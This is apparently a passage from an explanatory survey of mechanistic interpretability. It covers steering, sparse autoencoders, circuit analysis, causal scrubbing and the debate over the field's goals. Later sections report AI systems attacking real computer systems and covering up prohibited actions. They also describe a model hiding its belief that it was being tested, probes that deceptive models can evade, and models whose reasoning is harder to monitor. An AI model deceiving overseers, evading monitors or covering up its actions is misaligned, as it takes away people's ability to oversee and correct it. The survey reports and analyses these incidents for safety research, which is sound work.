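Later researchers narrowed the gap in steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined what a prompt does to activations and found that it changes them greatly at some words and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every word. They replaced the fixed push with

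$$a + \alpha\,\lambda(a)\,v$$

where λ is a small learned function that uses the activation to decide how hard to push at each point. They trained it to reproduce the changes that prompts cause and applied it at every layer. On part of AxBench, it beat prompting by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger Gemma model and by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller one. The gain came from expressing the concepts more strongly, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant.

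Whether steering works better than prompting also depends on the task. On the larger Gemma model, the filtered steering vectors of Xenos and colleagues scored 89.4 out of 100 for conveying emotions, against 76.7 for prompting. On AxBench, they scored 0.84, against 1.03 for prompting. The comparison somewhat favoured steering, because the researchers tuned its settings for each concept but used a short standard instruction as the prompt.

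AxBench checks only whether answers stay fluent and relevant, so it can miss other damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 15 measures that also covered knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. No steering method, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. When prompts were in languages other than English, the intended effect often remained, but side effects tended to get worse.

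For a developer who can write an instruction, prompting is still the standard for judging other methods. Steering can push a behaviour further, by an amount the developer can adjust, and the two also work together. In one of Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, the larger Gemma model followed 85.7% of formatting instructions with the prompt alone. Adding a steering vector at one layer raised this to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

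### What sparse autoencoders add

Sparse autoencoders did badly at steering in AxBench, even though Wu and colleagues took its 500 concepts from a list of autoencoder features. The labels may partly explain this, because software had named each feature, often after a particular word when the feature might represent something more general.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features differently, by matching their activity to the tags people had put on posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With these labels, steering performed about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. They kept only the best-matched features and tuned the steering strength for each one, so their result shows how well good features can steer a model, but not whether a developer will find a good feature for whatever concept they need.

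Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' messages. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that ordinary linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect at this, even on kinds of messages missing from the training data. The team had hoped that a classifier using a few understandable autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar messages. A classifier using one feature did poorly even on the training data. One using about twenty did well on familiar messages but distinctly worse than the linear probe on new kinds. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

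A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the unfamiliar messages, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Results from 2026 have not reversed that judgement for classification. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), classifiers using a sparse autoencoder's features tied with probes on raw activations across eight sets of texts, both scoring 92.21. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which the autoencoder seemed to have an advantage when it could combine information from a whole text, but the advantage shrank once ordinary probes could do the same.

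All these tests begin with a known target and labelled examples of it, which are what a probe needs. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the autoencoder helped earlier, when the researchers were asking what had changed in the model. They saw that the features for fake content had grown, which gave them something to test. They could not have found this with a probe unless someone had already thought to look for it.

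### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether someone who knows where a model stores a fact also knows where to change it. They located facts with a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model normally continues with "Seattle". The researchers add noise to the activations for "Space Needle" until the model no longer gives that answer, then restore the original activations in one part of the network at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Seattle" back, that layer seems to carry the fact.

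Earlier researchers had used such results to justify editing the middle layers, where the tracing effect was often strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues edited many facts at different layers and found that edits worked no better where tracing had located the fact, so tracing did not help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits often succeeded at layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact.

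The researchers wondered whether they had set the wrong task, since tracing restores a fact while editing replaces it. They tried several other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing helped to predict success in only one of them, which was making the model give the right answer despite the noise. Even there, knowing which layers were generally easy to edit, whatever the fact, was much more useful.

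Despite these results, tracing may still be right about what happens in an unedited model. Information passes through many layers before reaching the output, and an edit at one layer can override what another contributes. The layer that best explains the original answer may therefore not be the best one to edit.

Control can also succeed where explanation is missing or less accurate. Anthropic changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour without knowing the mechanism, as anyone who writes a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte found cases where matching the model's internal workings more closely gave less control. They trained one version of their steering method to reproduce the internal changes that a prompt causes, and another only to make the desired answer more likely. The second version worked better in most of their tests on formatting instructions. When they steered a single layer of the small language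 model Phi-3-mini, it followed 62.8% of the instructions with the second version and 29.3% with the first.

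## Explaining how a model works

To explain fully how a model produces a behaviour, researchers would have to state an algorithm that a person could follow with pencil and paper, and show that the network carries it out. Showing this is usually harder than stating the algorithm, because different algorithms can give the same answers. A pupil who multiplies 25 by 12 might do long multiplication or take a quarter of 1,200. Both methods give 300, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the pupil used.

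Philosophers who study explanation in biology have a similar standard. According to *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), an explanation identifies the parts and activities that regularly bring something about, with no gaps. To explain how a cell makes a protein, a biologist has to name the molecules involved and say what each one does, from the first step to the last. In a network, the parts are components such as neurons, and the activities are their calculations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. So far, researchers have come close to explanations without gaps only for small networks that do narrow tasks.

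### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition: adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. The team trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quickly learned to answer the others too. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking. By then the network must have had a general method of adding, and the team set out to find it in the weights.

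The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour takes up 30°. Adding 9 and 7 means turning the hand 270° for the 9 and another 210° for the 7. The total is 480°, or one full turn plus 120°, so the hand points to 4.

The network still has to read off the answer, and it does this by scoring every candidate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this step as undoing the rotation by each candidate's angle and checking how well the result matches. If we turn the hand back by 120°, the angle for 4, it returns exactly to 12. The score is the cosine of the angle that is left over, so 4 scores 1. Turning back by 150°, for 5, leaves the hand 30° away from 12 and scores 0.87. The candidate 10 leaves it on the opposite side of the clock and scores −1. In general, if each unit takes up an angle *w*, the score of candidate *c* for the sum *a* + *b* is

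$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The network has no hand to turn. It stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

$$\cos\big(w(a+b)\big)=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

If all 113 numbers sat in order around one circle, neighbours would be about 3° apart, and the right answer would score 1 while the next number scored 0.998. The network avoids such a close result by using five circles and adding up the scores. A step from one number to the next is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn, depending on the circle. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

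The first sign of this method was that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. This was only suggestive, so the researchers tested their explanation by changing the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula made of sines and cosines. Replacing those neurons' activations with values from the formula raised the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by only 3% and did not change its accuracy. When the researchers then kept only the terms that the rotation method needs, the loss fell by 77%, because the parts of the activations that the explanation left out had been making the network slightly worse.

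They also checked that the network depended on the five circles. Deleting any one of them from the output made the network's performance much worse, while deleting everything else improved it, reducing the loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training. They measured how much the network relied on the five circles at each stage and found that the rotation method had formed gradually, mostly between passes 1,400 and 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Even with this very good explanation, the researchers had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

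### A different method for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks on sums modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to decide how much to take from each part of its input. The other had fixed attention, which always took the same amount from each part. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention added angles as before, but the one with fixed attention used a method nobody had described.

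It averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 8. 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, toward 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, so the researchers named this the Pizza algorithm and called the one that adds angles the Clock.

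The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 11 and 5 also make 4 on a clock, but their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross, so it doesn't identify the answer. A network using this method should be less confident in its answer when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, whereas for the Clock the distance should make no difference. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they restricted the network to one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

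Which method a network learns seems to depend on what it can easily calculate. The Clock requires multiplication, which ordinary attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple neurons can easily compute. When the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the networks, the method changed abruptly between the two. Some networks used neither, and others ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel.

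An explanation of the first network would not have fitted the second, even though both had learned the same task from the same data. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that all these solutions implement the same abstract algorithm. That would help researchers know what to look for, but they would still need the details of a particular network to predict, for instance, which sums it tends to get wrong.

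Multiplication modulo a number looked much less orderly. When earlier researchers broke the networks' internals down into the waves that had worked for addition, they found every frequency, which suggested a more complicated method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the disorder to the choice of waves. With remainders after division by 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3. The remainder of 3² is 2, and the remainder of 3³ is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, just as 12 does. A researcher had to know this piece of number theory to think of arranging the numbers by their exponents. In that order, the network's internals used only a few frequencies, and its method was again addition on a clock.

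### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

To test whether a component matters, researchers usually ablate it, which means removing it and measuring how much worse the model performs. They can set its activations to zero, replace them with their average, or replace them with the activations from another input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for using activations from another input. Zeros and averages can put the network into states that never occur in normal use, so performance may drop for reasons unrelated to the missing information. A swapped activation looks normal but carries no information about the current input.

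Causal scrubbing extends this idea to a whole explanation. Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their results, and C doesn't matter. If so, we can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) without hurting the model's performance, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. We can replace C's activation with one from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the explanation allows, at random and all at once, and measures how much of its performance the model keeps.

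Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two partial versions of the explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and a version that combined all the claims preserved 72%. A more specific explanation allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. A vague explanation can therefore score better than a detailed, more informative one.

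The second test concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. An attention head is a component that picks out relevant earlier words and copies information from them. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry". The usual account of how these heads work preserved only 35% of performance. When the researchers added several other routes by which information reached the heads, their account preserved 86%.

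A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score too well because it leaves out a component that counteracts the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports problems with measures of faithfulness more generally.

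Middling scores are also hard to interpret. A few months after the method was published, one of its developers admitted to being confused about how to read them. An explanation that preserves half of a model's performance might be mostly right with small omissions, or basically wrong. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that the poor results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability, and that nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond toy models. For one toy model, a researcher reported that the explanation of modular addition held up when tested with a home-made version of causal scrubbing.

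### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". In more than 99% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the other name. A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice, and giving the one that is left.

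The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced one attention head's influence with what it would have been if the sentence had contained three unrelated names, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. Then they looked for the heads that influenced the important ones, and repeated the process. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Three main groups roughly match the steps of the rule. One detects that "John" has appeared before, another steers attention away from "John", and the third copies the name that still has attention.

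To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from similar sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But removing the three main heads that copy names reduced the preference by only 5%, because other heads took over, so the researchers had to add eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Two more heads lower the preference for the right name, perhaps preventing overconfident predictions.

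In a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to see whether both got equally worse at the task. They did when the researchers chose the heads at random. But a search for the worst combinations found differences as large as 87% of the original preference, so the model contained important components that the circuit lacked. The researchers also did not explain the layers of neurons between the attention layers. When they removed all of these layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

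The explanation did suggest a way to fool the model. Because the model relies on detecting the repeated name, the researchers repeated the other one too. Between the trip to the store and John's gift of a bottle of milk, they added a sentence about Mary having a good day. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The researchers admitted that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

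Other circuits have similar problems. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits and found that two could lose a fifth of their connections with little effect. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) says that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

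### Networks built to be easier to explain

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method of analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task while every other part was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

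One task is to close a string of text with the right quotation mark. Python allows single or double marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. In the sparse model, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the output, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It can do the task almost perfectly on its own, and the model fails at the task without it.

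In another task, the model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head closes two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average and make the model close one bracket too many, and that a very long list would dilute the average and make it close one too few. Both tricks worked. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, so a mechanism found in a sparse model led to a correct prediction about models that nobody had analyzed.

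Gao's post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares these results with the circuit from 2022. That circuit contains over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels for carrying information, and doesn't cover the layers of neurons. The new circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks that Gao considers roughly as complex. They were also tested somewhat more strictly. Wang and colleagues replaced the activity in the rest of the model with its average over similar sentences. Those averages still contain useful information, such as the fact that a name comes next. Gao and colleagues used averages over all kinds of training text.

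Not all of this progress is in explaining models. Wang and colleagues studied an existing model, while OpenAI built its models to be interpretable. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder but guesses that the methods can be extended to existing models. The tasks also differ somewhat, since closing a quotation mark takes one act of copying, while choosing a name means comparing several. A closer match is remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string, which takes two steps. The sparse model uses seven attention channels for this task, but the researchers could only partly explain the circuit. They also chose the three circuits to analyse by hand because these looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

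Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. The researchers have also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To work around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model's activations and applied the change to the ordinary model through the bridges, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the new type. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

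By July 2026, researchers were trying to explain single weights. A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. This was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model used for comparison. Sparsity therefore makes models easier to interpret beyond a few chosen tasks, but ordinary models remain as hard to interpret as before.

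### Can anyone understand a whole model?

Gao's stated goal is to understand neural networks fully. A commenter on the post asked what that could mean for a large model. The commenter thought the goal was unattainable if it meant that a person could answer any question about the model, because a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than any human can hold in mind.

The commenter then considered two weaker goals. The first was to look up the relevant details for one question at a time. Being certain of the answer would still require knowledge of the whole model, because something elsewhere in it could overturn the answer. The second was to accept a strong argument instead of certainty. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but had seen how often models repair themselves after damage or contain attention heads that work against the main effect, as GPT-2 does when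 it chooses a name. The commenter added that settling for partial answers is no longer especially ambitious.

Gao's post concedes that full understanding might be impossible and that nobody has a watertight definition of it, but argues that researchers can still measure whether they are getting closer. For example, they can check whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, or whether a model still works when they replace its activations with ones simulated from a written explanation. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of, so researchers have to start with weaker measures and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. Gao points out that AI developers have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence.

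This answers the worry that the field has no way to tell good work from bad. It doesn't answer the commenter's main objection, because scores could rise for years and then level off long before researchers can explain a whole model. Gao and colleagues mention a similar possibility in their paper, that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

### Explanation and understanding

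Philosophers of science were already debating whether an explanation that nobody can understand is still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues argue that it is, because adding detail to a correct explanation makes it harder to understand but no less correct. By this standard, a complete list of a network's multiplications and additions explains its output, and interpreting the network means turning that explanation into one that people can understand better.

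*Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) focuses more on what scientists lose when they cannot follow a model. Older models of cells in the brain's visual system were simple enough that a scientist could say, without calculating anything, that more light in a certain area would make the cell fire more. Neural networks now predict the responses of brain cells far more accurately, but what they have learned is spread across their weights, and scientists learn less from them about what the cells compute. Chirimuuta concludes that there is a trade-off between prediction and understanding for models of this kind.

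The argument relies on a test by the philosopher Henk de Regt, under which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing exact calculations. An oracle that made perfect predictions would fail this test, because nobody could see where its predictions came from. Anyone who knows that the model in the bracket circuit takes an average can see that a long list will cause trouble, so the circuit passes. The test also depends on what the theory's users already know. This fits the case of modular multiplication, where the network made sense only to someone who thought of writing numbers as powers.

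Chirimuuta also argues that scientists often gain understanding from idealised models that are not literally true. The rotation method is a mild example, because it ignores 79 of the network's 512 neurons and smooths out the rest, but still describes what the network does better than a list of weights would.

If good explanations can leave things out, researchers need a way to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* proposes that every mechanistic explanation must describe causes inside the network and make claims that evidence could prove wrong. Among explanations that do both, the most important virtues are simplicity, fruitfulness, and being hard to vary, meaning that changing the details would spoil the explanation. The rotation method does well on all three. It fits on a page, led to a discovery about training, and fails if we remove one of its circles. The circuit for choosing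 names does worse. Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, preserved the model's behaviour about as well on ordinary sentences. Only tests that removed more heads showed why the larger circuit was better.

Even an explanation with all these virtues only explains the network, which may not have learned how its subject works. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer that learned to predict the movements of planets from simulated orbits without discovering the laws behind them. A perfect account of that network would explain how it makes its predictions, but would not teach an astronomer the law of gravity.

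## The dispute over which goal should guide the field

Interpretability teams have limited staff and computing power, so they must choose which goal to put first. For years the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind prioritized explanation and hoped the other benefits would follow. In December 2025 DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering, and Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that goal the same month. A year later Anthropic's team changed its priorities too.

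### The case for full understanding

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the ambitious hope in the essay *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Superposition seemed to be the main obstacle at the time, because it kept researchers from separating a model's features and therefore from listing them. Olah hoped that overcoming it would let researchers build an account of a whole model from small pieces they had checked, and use that account to look for dangers nobody had thought to test for. Olah also thought the beauty of the structure inside networks was a reason to study it.

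Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability had a deadline, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, but worried that this would be too late. Anthropic's own target was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. To gain time, Amodei wanted other companies to invest more in interpretability. He also favoured controls on chip exports to China, so that democracies could use part of their lead in AI to work on it.

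Amodei's argument relies heavily on the possibility that models will deceive people. He writes that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be worth something, but nobody should depend on them. In one trial, a red team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The trial shows that the tools can help an investigation, but Amodei doesn't say how those teams would have done without them.

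Gao's defence, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, starts by comparing knowledge of a model's mechanisms to a debugger. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values, rerunning the program and guessing what went wrong, but each run gives only a little information, and the guesses can stay wrong for a long time. A debugger shows what is happening inside the program as it runs, which often exposes several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks that knowledge of mechanisms could similarly help distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, for instance that a model is honest and that it is scheming.

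Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to future models, which will probably be very different from today's. Someone who fixes software by switching settings until it works can't predict which later change will break it again. Gao expects the same of alignment methods that work for unknown reasons, and says we already know that many pragmatic methods will fail at some point. A developer who knows why a method works may at least be able to anticipate when it will fail.

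A reader of the post argued that if a developer trains a model until a probe for deceptive reasoning stops detecting any, the model may have become honest, or it may now represent deception in a form the probe can't read. Every method that only provides a signal has this problem, and it gets worse the harder the developer trains against the signal. A researcher who knew where the deception came from could correct the cause instead. The reader thinks researchers could still gain this kind of knowledge in time if powerful AI is more than a few years away and AI systems can do much of the research.

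### DeepMind's proxy tasks

Nanda, Engels and colleagues reached their position partly by looking back at their own mistakes. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to make any activation readable. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed. The scores improved, but a perfect reconstruction, which would have been very useful, was never likely. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what an autoencoder with a given error was good for. The team learned far more from seeing autoencoders perform worse than simpler probes on a practical task.

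The team now begins with what it calls a North Star, a goal directly connected to advanced AI going well. It then looks for a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run today to track progress towards that goal. To choose one, its members ask whether success would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star, which a better reconstruction score would not do.

Suppose the North Star is to know how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Researchers could train a model to misbehave only when it treats a situation as real, then see which methods bring out the misbehaviour during a test. Because they had trained in the behaviour, they would know the right answer and could compare steering with something simpler, such as a reworded prompt. The team recommends using the simplest method that works. It also leaves room for projects that start from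 curiosity, provided researchers have some way to notice when an interesting question isn't producing progress.

This approach is modeled on Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda put the audit first among the influential cases in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the announcement.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that the useful results so far have come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete understanding still looks far out of reach. They do not say that reverse engineering is useless or that everyone should give it up. They admit that their new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and don't much care what people call it.

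### Judging work by the decisions it leads to

Orgad and colleagues want a similar discipline for the whole field, but for other goals as well as safety. They rate how actionable a piece of work is by its concreteness, or how precisely it specifies an action, and its validation, or how much evidence shows that the action helps.

In the lending example, the bank's research team could have written that its probe might one day make lending fairer. That claim would score low on both concreteness and validation. An instruction to subtract a particular vector at a particular layer would be concrete, but it would still lack validation until someone tried it on real applications, and the team's own attempt failed.

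Orgad and colleagues rate early research on circuits, including the GPT-2 circuit for choosing names, low on both dimensions, but they still call such exploratory work imperative. They give high ratings to methods for editing facts, the Sonnet 4.5 audit, and an experiment in which Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters chess concepts from AlphaZero.

They blame the shortage of such work largely on incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Gao, on the other side of the dispute, similarly complains that nobody wants to write a paper whose stricter tests make its results look no more impressive than earlier ones. Both complaints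 can be true, because a field that rewards novelty will neglect rigour as well as usefulness.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that a working application is evidence for the finding behind it, since an artefact of the analysis would be unlikely to help anyone. Model editing complicates this argument, because the edits often work even though causal tracing turned out to be no help in choosing which layer to edit. An action can succeed when part of the reasoning behind it is wrong, so researchers still have to test the explanation separately.

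### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known supporter of the ambitious programme. Its main long-term aim was to understand networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that this was no longer the main focus. The team now favours research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

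The team has taken up two practical problems. One is monitoring, which here means catching misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words. The other is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. The team also continues to do basic science on how models think and generalise from their training. Some of this work describes a model's thinking at a higher level, without first breaking the network into parts.

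Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Developers can monitor a model by reading its outputs and its written reasoning, but this works only while the important thinking appears in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that trend continues, developers will increasingly have to inspect activations.

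Real incidents have also created work for the team. Claude and other AI systems have attacked the computer systems of real people and organisations, and have tried to cover up actions their instructions prohibited. Investigating these incidents often requires working out what the model was "thinking" at the time. A model that puts a security flaw into monitoring code may be scheming or confused, and a company should respond very differently to each. The company also needs evidence that outsiders will accept.

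The remaining reason is that translating activations into ordinary language is turning out to be feasible, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this translation with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

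During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the descriptions did better than those using the baseline methods.

Nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true or even readable. If the first copy always wrote "a nurse is asking" when the user was a teacher, and the second copy learned to rebuild the teacher activation from those words, the pair would get a perfect score and mislead every reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, so this doesn't seem to happen usually, but a good reconstruction can't rule it out in a particular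 case. Anthropic already bases monitors in production on tools that translate activations, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Amodei's target for 2027 was to detect most problems reliably, which doesn't strictly require a full explanation of the model. Anthropic has kept that goal but is now trying to reach it in a different way.

### Objections from both sides

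In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer and argued that other methods would usually work better. Segerie also worried that the research would help companies build more capable models. Orgad and colleagues discuss this dual-use worry but count better performance among the benefits of interpretability.

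Later comparisons of steering with prompting, and of sparse autoencoders with simple probes, mostly support Segerie's main argument. But these comparisons used tasks where researchers knew what they were looking for and could check the result. The argument is less convincing for a model that may behave differently when it is being tested. The alternatives are also weaker than they were in 2023 because models now write down less.

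Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called mechanistic interpretability a misguided quest in 2025. They compared neural networks with other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, which scientists can rarely explain by starting from the smallest parts. They also doubted that anyone could compress a huge model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to study patterns across many neurons, as researchers do when they build a steering vector from averages. When DeepMind announced its pivot, Hendrycks wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. If so, the outcome is evidence against full decomposition but not against most of the newer work, since probes and translated activations also start from the larger patterns.

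The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* attacks the pragmatists, arguing that a field that judges research only by results will select against understanding. In its example, a committee choosing between a slightly better probe in three months and an explanation in three years of why probes fail, which might never come, will keep choosing the probe. One response to DeepMind's post argued similarly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and that they would have achieved little if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven the advances in AI that everyone was now worried about.

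An example from Orgad and colleagues fits all of these views fairly well. Research on induction heads later influenced the design of Mamba, a competing type of network, by identifying an ability that Mamba's predecessors lacked. Nobody could have predicted this benefit when the research began. The example also illustrates what Segerie feared, because the discovery helped improve a model's capabilities and did nothing obvious for safety.

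### What evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts, above all whether full understanding is possible. The best evidence against this is that researchers have so far explained only small networks and narrow tasks well. OpenAI's research on sparse circuits went further, but only in models built to be interpretable.

Cammarata thinks the record is misleading because researchers drew the wrong conclusion from InceptionV1, an early image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, which convinced many researchers that networks mix unrelated concepts together. Cammarata instead blames faults in the network's design and weak tools. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret once the design is modernized, with no change in size or training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly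 legible. If he is right, DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders is weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible, because the autoencoders were separating concepts that were never very mixed.

His argument particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about buying or working with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. That interest is a reason to test the argument soon, but it is not evidence that the argument is correct.

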